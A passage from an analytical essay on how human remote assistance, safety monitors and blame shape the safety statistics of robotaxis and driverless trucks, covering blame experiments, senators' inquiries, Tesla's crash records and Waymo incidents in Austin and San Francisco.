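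If an alert arrives for a tank that the operator believes is full, the tank is still 99.8% likely to be empty, because false alerts are far rarer than memory lapses. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels, and stopping to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production.

| Action | Chance that it is a mistake | Cost of the mistake (shekels) | Expected cost (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the tank | 0.22% | 5,040 | 11 |
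| Go and check | 99.78% | 750 | 748 |

A rational operator flushes the tank despite their doubts. The alert therefore always determines the action, so H(X | Y) is zero and the operator's causal responsibility is also zero.

The researchers then asked five employees to judge a story in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined about 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility, but the other four, including the finance chief, held the operator fully or almost fully responsible. In another story, the operator checked an alert that turned out to be correct, and checking it cost the dairy 750 shekels. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the loss, so an operator at this dairy could apparently be blamed whether they trusted an alert or doubted it.

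Five people are too few to support a general claim, and Douer and colleagues call the responses anecdotal. The critics in the first story also had some justification. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours, so this alert was much more likely to be false than an average one. Several critics said the operator should have consulted the supervisor. A score of zero is right for the general policy of following alerts, but following this one may still have been unreasonable.

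ResQu also measures something different from safety credit. In terms of the earlier model, it does not distinguish the failures a person catches from the dangerous events they cause. For example, a remote agent might receive a suggested answer to each yes-or-no question, with "yes" and "no" equally common, and override 10% of the suggestions of each kind. Their causal responsibility would be 0.47 whether every override corrected a software error or introduced a new one.

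The two measures are connected at zero, however. If an agent always does what the software suggests, the result is the same as if the software had acted alone, so the agent catches no errors and deserves no safety credit. A developer who claims credit for that agent has inflated the safety claim, and anyone who blames the agent for a wrong suggestion has probably made the mistake Elish describes.

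The model describes averages over many events, assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and ignores timing. These limits matter for vehicles, where a safety monitor may have full authority to brake but only half a second to do it. A model of that case has to account for the time available.

### Mock jurors and ambulance crews

Two studies from November 2026 examine judgments that might carry more weight than online ratings. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as the deletion of a company's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide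 the fault again without it.

Three jurors who had started with the same split show how differently people handled this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who scaled up the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

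In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This count includes the second juror, who kept the remaining parties in proportion. A stricter count, limited to cases where the victim and user ended up with more than their proportional share, gives 26 of 95 responses, or 27%. The stricter figure seems better, unless one already thinks the company should answer for everything its AI does.

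People can ordinarily put most of the blame on a robotaxi's software, but the legal rule requires them to assign that fault to a company or a person before it can affect a verdict. However, these cases had no fallback operator, and the user had chosen to use the AI, so they don't show how much of the fault people would assign to a remote agent.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 fire service staff at one station in Himeji, Japan. The researchers explained that nobody on board an autonomous ambulance would need to use the steering wheel or pedals, then asked who would be most responsible if it crashed. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the onboard crew, eight chose the automation or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers for emergency driving were similar. The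 18 who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85% of the responsibility.

The staff were describing their own job, so what looks like blame without control may instead reflect a professional duty towards patients and the public, or an assumption that the crew would still supervise the vehicle. The questions were about crashes in general, not a particular failure, and only one respondent had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle.

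### The missing experiment on remote operators

No published experiment appears to test how people blame a remote operator for a vehicle crash. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes the closest study, in which participants judged a military drone pilot who had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. They held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Because the pilot was making a moral decision rather than backing up failed automation, we can infer little about robotaxis from the result.

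It is also unclear from the existing experiments how much people would blame a remote assistant. The assistant has no steering wheel or brake, which might reduce blame. But a wrong answer is a definite act, and people strongly blame a driver whose intervention causes a crash. The Austin school bus case could fit either pattern. If the car would otherwise have kept waiting, the agent's answer resembles a bad intervention. If the car would have driven off anyway, both the agent and the software failed, and people might blame the software less, as Awad and Levine found.

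Generalising to other robots is even harder. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites an experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner when the researchers described it as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when the researchers described it as non-autonomous. The way a company describes its robot might therefore affect how much people blame its staff.

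### From public opinion to verdicts and safety cases

The experiments give decent evidence that people blame a machine less when a human also failed, but weaker evidence that they ignore limits on the human's control. Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers, and that federal safety standards might be needed to correct this. That is a lot to infer from a gap of 2.6 points in their only representative sample. Franklin and colleagues argue that small gaps can grow because people tend to adopt the majority view around them. Their experiments did not test this, and the same process would also magnify the tendency they found to blame machines more.

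Unlike the participants in these studies, jurors in a real trial hear days of evidence, follow legal instructions and argue with one another. Many cases never reach a jury. The Tempe case ended in a guilty plea, so no jury weighed Vasquez's fault against Uber's. Crash investigators differ even more from the participants. They have vehicle logs and months to work, and the NTSB's findings on Tempe covered failures by the company as well as the operator.

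Safety cases depend on how engineers classify incidents. An experiment could give these engineers logs of the same software error, with and without a remote agent who failed to catch it, and ask whether they would record a software failure. If they discounted the error as Awad and Levine's participants did, the automation's record would look better just because a human was present. Without that test, the experiments on public blame cannot establish that blaming operators inflates safety figures.

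## The argument that human help hides weaknesses in automation

If people rescue an automated system often enough, its record can make it look safer than it is, even when everyone is honest and no one blames an operator. Critics point to three causes: developers pool the results of the human and the machine, companies don't disclose how much people help, and engineers design parts assuming that a driver will cope when they break.

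### Rescued failures in the record

Suppose a robotaxi misreads a junction, asks for help, gets the right answer and finishes its trip. The company records a completed ride and a few more autonomous miles without a crash, just as it would if the software had read the junction correctly. The mistake counts towards f, the automation-alone rate, but not towards H, the whole-operation rate.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, explain that failures often go unreported when the consequences were small and the system is still running, because reporting takes effort and there seems little reason to do it. They are most worried about developers who remove a backup because of a good record that the backup helped to produce. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied on software to do the job of an earlier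 model's hardware interlocks. Those interlocks had masked a similar software fault in the earlier model. A developer who cites safe miles with a safety driver as grounds for removing that driver is making the same inference.

Counting interventions is an obvious remedy, but it creates its own problems. A company that measures its progress by a falling number of interventions puts its staff under pressure to record fewer. Koopman and colleagues add that a long list of malfunctions can even make people more confident in a system, because it recovered from every one.

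Some requests to Waymo's remote staff, however, are about whether the car is clean or still has someone in it. Counting these as failures would make the software look worse than it is. The important measure is how often help prevented something dangerous, and only the companies have the records to estimate it.

### What seven companies would not disclose

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven American developers of automated vehicles. In one, he asked how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what share of them lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. In March, his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reported that all seven had refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

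The companies gave a range of reasons in their letters. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency varies and that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, is confident in its procedures.

| Company | Answer on how often people help |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | The rate changes constantly, and without standard definitions the figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Also confidential. |
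| Motional | No rate. Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. |
| Nuro | Specific details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. |
| Tesla | Skipped the question. Some answers would reveal trade secrets. |
| Waymo | The raw number of requests is not material to the software's performance. Also a trade secret. |
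| Zoox | No rate. Staff are involved only when the vehicle asks. |

Only Motional's answer includes numbers, but they are shares of an unstated total. Obstacles' share of interactions could fall from 90% to 6% whether the number of interactions per mile fell, stayed the same or rose.

Waymo's objection is the most substantial. In a letter for the company, Ryan McNamara says that its cars ask for help in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. If so, the raw count of requests would greatly overstate how much the cars depend on people. Ranking companies by that count could also put them in the wrong order, because software that asks whenever it is unsure will generate more requests than software that guesses, and may well be safer. In the model, the cautious software has a higher q,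 the share of dangerous failures in which the automation asks for help.

This also weakens Markey's inference that frequent help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. Frequent help might reflect either poor or careful software, and infrequent help might come from software that often makes errors without detecting them.

But Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the driving plan, and Waymo's objection to raw counts doesn't apply to that figure. Waymo's two reasons for withholding the data are also hard to reconcile. McNamara wrote that the number of requests is immaterial to understanding the software's performance, but also that the requested data would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. Perhaps only the share of changed plans is revealing, in which case regulators should want that figure.

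May Mobility is right that the companies' figures aren't currently comparable, which is a good reason to agree on definitions. The point about constant change is weaker, because companies publish crash rates even though those also change as the software improves.

Outsiders cannot work out the missing rate from what the companies disclosed. Waymo said that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, supporting 400,000 trips and over 4 million miles a week. That is about 106 seconds of staff time per trip. If each answer takes 30 seconds, agents who never paused could give three or four answers per trip. If they spend most of their shifts waiting, the number could be close to zero. The staffing does support Waymo's statement that nobody continuously watches each car, since the fleet has more than 3,000 cars.

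### A statistic that would answer both sides

The earlier model suggests what to ask for instead. Let a be the number of dangerous events per million miles that people prevent, which equals f × p. As before, g is the number they cause. Rearranging the formula for the whole-operation rate gives

f = H − g + a

In the invented fleet from earlier, that is 2.88 − 0.1 + 7.22, or 10 dangerous events per million miles. If the dangerous events are crashes, outsiders can already estimate H from crash reports. To calculate the automation-alone rate, they need only the number of crashes people prevented and the number they caused. Failures in which the software never requested help need no separate count, because H already includes any that ended in a crash.

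A company could estimate both figures by replaying its logged sessions in a simulator with the human's input removed. The estimates would exclude questions about dirty seats and requests that the car resolved by itself, which should satisfy Waymo. A shared definition of a dangerous event would partly satisfy May Mobility. The raw material already exists, since Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training.

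The estimate would be only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about what the car does when nobody replies and how other road users react. The company would choose both assumptions, so an outside auditor would probably have to check them.

An easier option is to use the figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions in which human input changed the plan. Combined with the number of sessions per mile, it gives an upper bound on *a* for remote assistants, because an answer that doesn't change the plan can't have prevented a crash. The bound could be far too high, since most changes of plan probably just get a stuck car moving. But calculating it requires no simulation, and a company with a very low bound would have a strong reply to its critics.

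Disclosure would not necessarily embarrass the companies. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" in handling rare situations, and argues that the industry should get serious about how effective it is. A high value of a would be evidence that the staff are doing valuable work, and it would also mean that the software needs them.

### Parts designed for a driver who is no longer there

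A safety case can also include credit for a human who has left the vehicle entirely. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, tells engineers to rate the hazards that malfunctions create in three ways:

- **Severity:** how badly people could be hurt.
- **Exposure:** how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- **Controllability:** how likely it is that the driver or others could avoid the harm.

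Together the ratings determine an integrity level, from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development and testing. For hazards with the worst severity and exposure ratings, the level is D if fewer than 90% of drivers could normally avoid the harm, C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could. The driver's skill therefore reduces how reliable the part has to be. The University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) describes this reliance on the driver as fundamental to the industry's model of risk.

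That is reasonable for a car with a driver. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), also by Koopman, Kane and Black, is about what happens when a developer adds self-driving software and removes the driver. The software then becomes responsible for every emergency task that the car's designers had left to the driver. These include pressing the brake pedal much harder after the power assist fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, and stopping when debris shatters the windscreen or the headlights go out at speed. Developers who can't see the car maker's original analysis may not know all of these tasks.

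To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the brakes lose power assist once in a million hours of driving, and 99% of drivers can still stop safely. Harm then follows once in 100 million hours. If self-driving software replaces the driver and can't compensate, harm follows once in a million hours, even though the brakes are as reliable as before. A remote assistant is unlikely to help, because the car needs more braking force within a second or two and the assistant has no brake pedal.

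Unlike the other problems, this one would not be revealed by disclosing more about today's remote staff. The credit is in an old analysis of the car, and f is higher than the developer believes. Koopman and colleagues recommend analyzing the car's components again without assuming a driver, and expecting defects reported in similar production cars to occur.

It is less clear how often developers make this mistake. Koopman and colleagues say they have noticed or experienced the emergencies they list, but they don't describe a driverless crash caused by one. *Controllability and Driving Automation* makes the opposite complaint, that applying the existing definitions without a driver leads to stringent integrity requirements, higher costs and less reuse of parts, even for parts that play no role in the automation. This suggests that engineers who redo the analysis remove the credit for a driver.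 The danger is greatest for a company that fits its software to another manufacturer's car and relies on the original certification. Tesla builds both the car and the software, so it at least has access to the assumptions.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. By mid-January 2026, the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 reported crashes, or one every 57,000 miles, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). Electrek pointed out that a safety monitor who could intervene at any moment was aboard for every reported mile.

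Companies have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A monitor who stops the car in time leaves no crash to report. When Tesla released its first mileage figure, Electrek noted that there was no data on how often monitors prevented crashes. The 14 crashes are therefore the ones that got past both the software and the monitor. How bad the software was depends almost entirely on a number that nobody outside Tesla knows:

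| Share of would-be crashes that monitors prevented | Crashes per million miles without monitors | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.5 | 57,000 |
| 50% | 35 | 29,000 |
| 90% | 175 | 5,700 |

These figures assume that the monitors caused no crashes themselves. The higher shares are also less plausible than they look, because monitors can't prevent some crashes. One of the 14, for example, was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla.

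Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes reported to NHTSA since July 2025. Monitors were aboard for 19 of them. The other 24 involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September.

That is roughly one driverless crash every 83,000 miles, slightly better than the early record with monitors. If monitors had been preventing nine out of ten crashes and nothing else had changed, removing them would have multiplied the crash rate by ten.

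This counts against the idea that monitors were hiding terrible software, but less strongly than it might seem. Tesla presumably improved the software in the meantime, and it could choose when and where to remove the monitors. Remote staff were also still available. Because the crash counts are small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash for the early monitored period, and from about 55,000 to 130,000 for the driverless one. These ranges overlap, so the crash rates in the two periods might not differ at all.

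Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported Tesla's total mileage as of its July earnings call. By Motorhead's count, there had been at least six driverless crashes by then, or at best one every 63,000 miles or so. There were between 15 and 18 more over the next 1.6 million miles, or about one every 90,000 to 110,000 miles. On these figures, the rate per mile fell. Tesla's "zero notable incidents" could be true, depending on what counts as notable, but a reader would be unlikely to infer from it that there had been any crashes.

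### Crashes with a remote driver

Tesla's operation also shows that human help can make automation look worse. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, and Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver was in control. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, noted in July that Tesla had formally classed the crash in one of its filings as a remote-operator collision. But Tesla reported all five crashes to NHTSA with its self-driving system "verified engaged", and for two of them it did not list the remote operator in the field for who was driving.

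In the model, these crashes belong in g because a person caused them, so counting them against the software overstates its crash rate. But they do reveal a weakness in the automation. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took over. These cases are in the public record only because the remote driver then crashed. Tesla also has not published how many times a remote driver moved a stuck car without hitting anything.

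### Why the human benchmarks disagree

Several articles compared Tesla's early record with that of human drivers and reached very different answers. Gioino reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's benchmark, and eight times as often by another. Electrek's figure was nine. They disagree mainly because they count different crashes:

| Benchmark for human drivers | Miles per crash |
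|---|---|
| The figure that Gioino attributes to NHTSA | 500,000 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 |
| Electrek's figure, with an estimate for crashes not reported to the police | 200,000 |

Robotaxi companies report contacts that most people would never mention to the police. Tesla's early crashes included backing into objects at 1 and 2 mph. In Dallas in September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger alleged having sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. This appears in NHTSA's data as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalisation. A human driver hitting the same pothole would probably not appear in any crash statistics.

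The lower benchmarks are therefore fairer, but they rest on estimates. Tesla calculates its national rate of minor collisions partly from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars, and that ratio may not hold for other makes. National averages also include long stretches of motorway, while a robotaxi in Austin drives on city streets. Tesla redacted its descriptions of the early crashes, which made it hard to judge who was at fault.

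Even so, the early robotaxi record was poor by any of these benchmarks. With reasonable allowance for chance, the robotaxis managed at best about 105,000 miles per crash, only around half the most lenient benchmark. That comparison also makes the software look better than it was, because the human drivers in the benchmark had no monitor beside them. The comparison was less clear for robotaxis in general. Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one.

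More miles should help, if companies report supervised and unsupervised miles separately. Tesla now publishes a weekly robotaxi safety report, which Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, used to report 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin in the week ending October 18. But in December Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" robotaxi miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether it included supervised miles. It probably did, because reaching 10 million without them would have required the driverless fleet to average almost 900,000 miles a week in October and November, and its best week across all cities by mid-October was 558,000. Dividing future crashes by that total would mix two operations with different amounts of human help.

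### Tesla's supervised-driving statistics

Tesla also publishes safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in its customers' cars. The driver must pay attention throughout, so every figure describes the human and the machine together. For instance, Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes with the system than in manually driven Teslas.

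On June 16, 2026, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims that the system is seven or ten times safer than human driving. According to a summary of the letter by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), they objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crashes, and compares its new cars with the whole US fleet, which includes many older ones. The lane-change figure at least avoids the second problem, because it compares Teslas with Teslas.

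One of their questions was about crashes that happen soon after a driver takes over. Tesla's calculations use a five-second window after the system disengages, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. For example, the software might steer towards a parked lorry, and the driver might grab the wheel and miss the lorry, but lose control and hit a wall eight seconds later. NHTSA's order would cover that crash, but a five-second window would leave it out. If Tesla then counted it as a crash in manual driving, the crash would also make the human baseline look worse.

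Drivers are especially likely to take over when the software is doing something dangerous, so a short window could exclude the crashes that matter most. A long window could include crashes that the software probably had nothing to do with, such as when a driver calmly switches the system off and hits something 25 seconds later. The 30-second rule is meant to make companies report crashes that might be relevant, and doesn't establish what caused them. Tesla could largely settle the matter by publishing how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after the system is switched off, because if there are few, the choice of window hardly matters.

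Tesla relies on data that its cars transmit automatically, so the senators also asked whether it misses crashes that damage a car's communications equipment or happen where there is no signal. Such damage seems more likely in severe crashes, so any gap would probably make the system look safer than it is. The senators asked for answers by July 7. Their questions don't establish that Tesla's figures are wrong.

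Even if drivers are much safer with the system, that is little evidence of how safe the software would be in an empty car. The word "Supervised" in the product's name discloses the driver's role, but anyone who uses the figures to argue that driverless Teslas are safe leaves that out.

### What the whole-operation rate can defend

Robotaxi companies can answer much of this argument by pointing out that people on the road encounter the whole operation, including the remote staff, so its crash rate is the one that affects them. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. If those figures are right, the people who avoided injury are no worse off for the help of an agent in Michigan or the Philippines. A human driver's crash record likewise includes the benefit of anti-lock brakes.

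The reply defends the claim that Waymo's current service is safer than the human driving it is compared with. A city deciding whether to allow that service, or an insurer setting its premium, should mostly care about H. The reply also answers critics who treat any human involvement as proof that the safety figures are fake.

It does not justify claiming that the software would be as safe by itself, which Waymo argues separately, partly by saying that its remote staff play no part in avoiding collisions. It also does not justify applying an old crash rate to a new operation. Tesla's 14 crashes occurred in a service with a monitor in every car, and Tesla began phasing out that arrangement on January 22.

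Waymo's operation is changing too, though more gradually. McNamara told Markey that requests for help per mile have fallen substantially, and that Waymo expects them to keep falling and will adjust staffing accordingly. If the software is improving as he describes, fewer agents per car may be safe. But the past crash rate can't establish that, because Waymo recorded it with more human help.

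## The reply that the vehicle is safe without the remote human

Most robotaxi and driverless-truck companies answer that they claim no safety credit for their remote staff. They say their vehicles do all the driving and would stay safe if nobody answered a request for help. They made this case in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

### What the companies told Markey

Waymo's letter is the most detailed. McNamara wrote that remote agents don't watch the cars. The software sends a question, and an agent from a general pool answers it, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the answer. The requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", because the car does its own braking and swerving. Waymo repeated the main points in a blog post the same day, *Advice, not control* (2026).

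The delay in getting remote help supports Waymo's position on collisions. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or about 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The agent then needs time to look and respond. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 150 feet in three seconds, so engineers could not sensibly rely on an agent to prevent it from hitting a child who steps into the road.

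Aurora made a similar claim about its trucks. Interiano wrote that under Aurora's safety requirements, a specialist's failure to answer should not affect the truck's safety. If no specialist responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano compared the specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

Aurora also led the work on defining remote assistance for the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 guidance. Under that definition, the automation alone works out how to carry out a remote agent's suggestion safely. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the guidance and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed it. The audit is decent evidence about how Waymo trains its agents and organises their work. It is weaker evidence that a car will ignore an agent's wrong answer, because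 the definition makes the automation responsible for safety without establishing that it can handle that responsibility.

Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, made the broadest promise. He wrote that a Zoox robotaxi can pull over without a connection to its remote staff and that it would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Nuro and May Mobility also said their software can override or reject unsafe input. Motional said its remote staff are not a "failsafe" and have never contributed to a crash or near miss.

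Tesla's position is less clear. Karen Steakley wrote for the company that its software is designed to drive safely in common and uncommon situations without remote assistance. But Tesla's operators can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. Steakley also wrote that remote roles "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Even McNamara called it "a helpful safety redundancy" when a Waymo car asks for help that it could manage without. These phrases are hard to reconcile with a claim to take no credit, since a redundancy is a safety measure. The companies may only have meant to reassure a senator, but anyone writing a safety case would have to specify whether the redundancy counts.

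### What follows if the companies are right

If the companies are right, human fallback does little to inflate the claimed safety. When a car is as safe with no answer from remote staff as with a correct one, the staff prevent no dangerous events, so *a* in the earlier formula is zero. If the car also ignores every wrong answer, the staff cause no dangerous events, and *g* is zero. The formula f = H − g + a then becomes f = H, and the fleet's crash record is the software's record.

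That conclusion depends on three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

- The vehicle can wait safely when nobody answers.
- The vehicle can reject bad advice.
- The vehicle's service record owes nothing to remote help.

The known incidents involve Waymo and Tesla, so they don't directly test what Aurora and Zoox said about their own vehicles.

### The school bus in Austin

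The school bus case of January 12, 2026, is the best-documented test of whether a car rejects bad advice. According to the NTSB, it happened on a clear, dry morning on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. The bus was heading west and had stopped in the right lane. The Waymo was heading east in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it, and the Waymo sent its remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Before the agent answered, another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo then set off past the bus, as did the car behind it.

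Five human drivers broke the same law at the same stop, without any remote agent to mislead them. That is relevant to comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, but it doesn't support the claim that the car can reject bad advice. This car had stopped correctly, received a wrong answer and acted on it. Markey's office concluded that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances, and asked whether the agent had seen out-of-date information. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the wrong answer, because the bus had stopped and was already signalling. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or how long they looked.

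The NTSB also does not appear to have determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account, dated March 3, 2026, describes every aspect of the case as under investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

Two days after the preliminary account, a trade magazine published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), though the article itself correctly reported that the investigation was still open. The Star's headline, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), named the robotaxis instead. Two headlines are a small sample, but the first is an example of what Elish warned about, blaming the operator before anyone has finished examining the design.

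Human error also doesn't explain the wider pattern well. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars before the company's recall in December 2025. Claims Journal reported that in one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case in Austin on March 25, 2026. Wrong answers from agents might have contributed to some of these, but Waymo recalled the cars to fix their software.

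### Why a car would accept a wrong answer

A car can most easily reject advice that its own sensors contradict. In McNamara's example, an agent suggested a path around an obstruction. The car detected a cyclist about to enter that path, waited for the cyclist to pass, and then followed the suggestion.

The question about the school bus was different, because the car was asking for the very fact it would need to check the answer. Bayes' rule shows the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the signals are active:

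| Car's estimate that the signals are active | Estimate after one "No" |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 84% |

Although the car can reasonably overrule the agent when it is almost certain, it will mostly follow the agent's advice when it is very uncertain, because that is why it asks. The promise that the car will reject bad advice is therefore least reliable when the advice matters most.

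Engineers can still make the car cautious. If they treat passing a loading school bus as 100 times worse than waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when it puts the chance that the bus is loading below about 1%. At 7% it would wait or ask a second agent. Two independent "No" answers would lower an initial estimate of 60% to about 0.4%. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an agent's answer, so the Austin car may have worked differently. But the company decided, directly or through training, how much a single "No" should count.

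The Star reported that the Waymo sent its question because other cars were passing the bus. The NTSB gives the order of events but not the reason for the question. If The Star is right, the software correctly stopped for the bus, and then its confidence fell because other drivers were illegally passing the bus. A designer could fix that without retraining the remote agents.

Waymo's promise is also limited to path suggestions, so it does not cover an answer about a bus's lights. McNamara wrote that Waymo designed its software to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that the company checks this in every software release. At May Mobility, agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so a person's approval can permit something that the software would not normally do by itself.

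### The red light in San Francisco

An earlier case partly supports the companies' reply and partly undermines it. In January 2024, a Waymo car waiting at a junction in San Francisco began to move forward while the light was red. It detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. There was no contact, and the report lists no injuries.

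These details come from a crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The narrative doesn't explain why the car entered the junction or mention a remote agent. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, quotes a March 2024 Forbes article about what appears to be the same event. According to Forbes, Waymo reported that the car went through the light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command.

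The car followed the bad advice about the light, but it protected itself and the rider once its sensors detected the moped, much as McNamara says it should. Together with the Austin case, this suggests that Waymo's software can override a person about a visible obstacle but has twice followed a person who was wrong about a signal. Avoiding the obstacle may not be enough, since the rider fell while reacting to a car that should not have been moving.

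Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles in its letter, and its software may have rejected many wrong answers from remote staff that nobody outside the company knows about. Markey asked each company to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo declined, citing confidentiality. It could answer its critics fairly easily by deliberately giving its software wrong answers in simulation, including some about traffic lights and buses, and publishing how often the software rejected them.

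### What happens while the car waits

A car that stops and waits for help is usually safer than one that carries on without it, but how safe it is depends on where it stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company's explanation that its cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing at a dead traffic light. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

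The same statement contains good evidence for Waymo's side. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo said it designed them to treat such a junction as a four-way stop. But the backlog shows why an average response time is a poor guide to how long cars wait in an emergency. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and 500 cars request help at the same moment. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits more than three and a half minutes. On a normal day, the same staff might answer almost every request immediately.

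Smith writes that a system arguably belongs at level 3 of the SAE scale, not level 4, if it pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not. Level 4 automation must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while level 3 automation may rely on a person to take over. Smith has pressed SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company can truthfully say that its car reached a stable stop, even if it is blocking a junction.

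*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes a second case. In March 2026, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A police officer scanned a code on the Waymo to contact the company, got into the front seat and drove the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

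Neither event is known to have injured anyone, and neither would necessarily appear in a count of crashes. But they undermine the claim that cars can always wait safely, if "safely" covers people outside the car as well as its passengers. Waymo has also prepared for a more dangerous case, in which a car stops in the lane of a fast road. It built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move the car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. McNamara says nobody has used it outside training, which suggests the need is rare. But the tool would be pointless if Waymo were sure its cars could always reach the shoulder by themselves.

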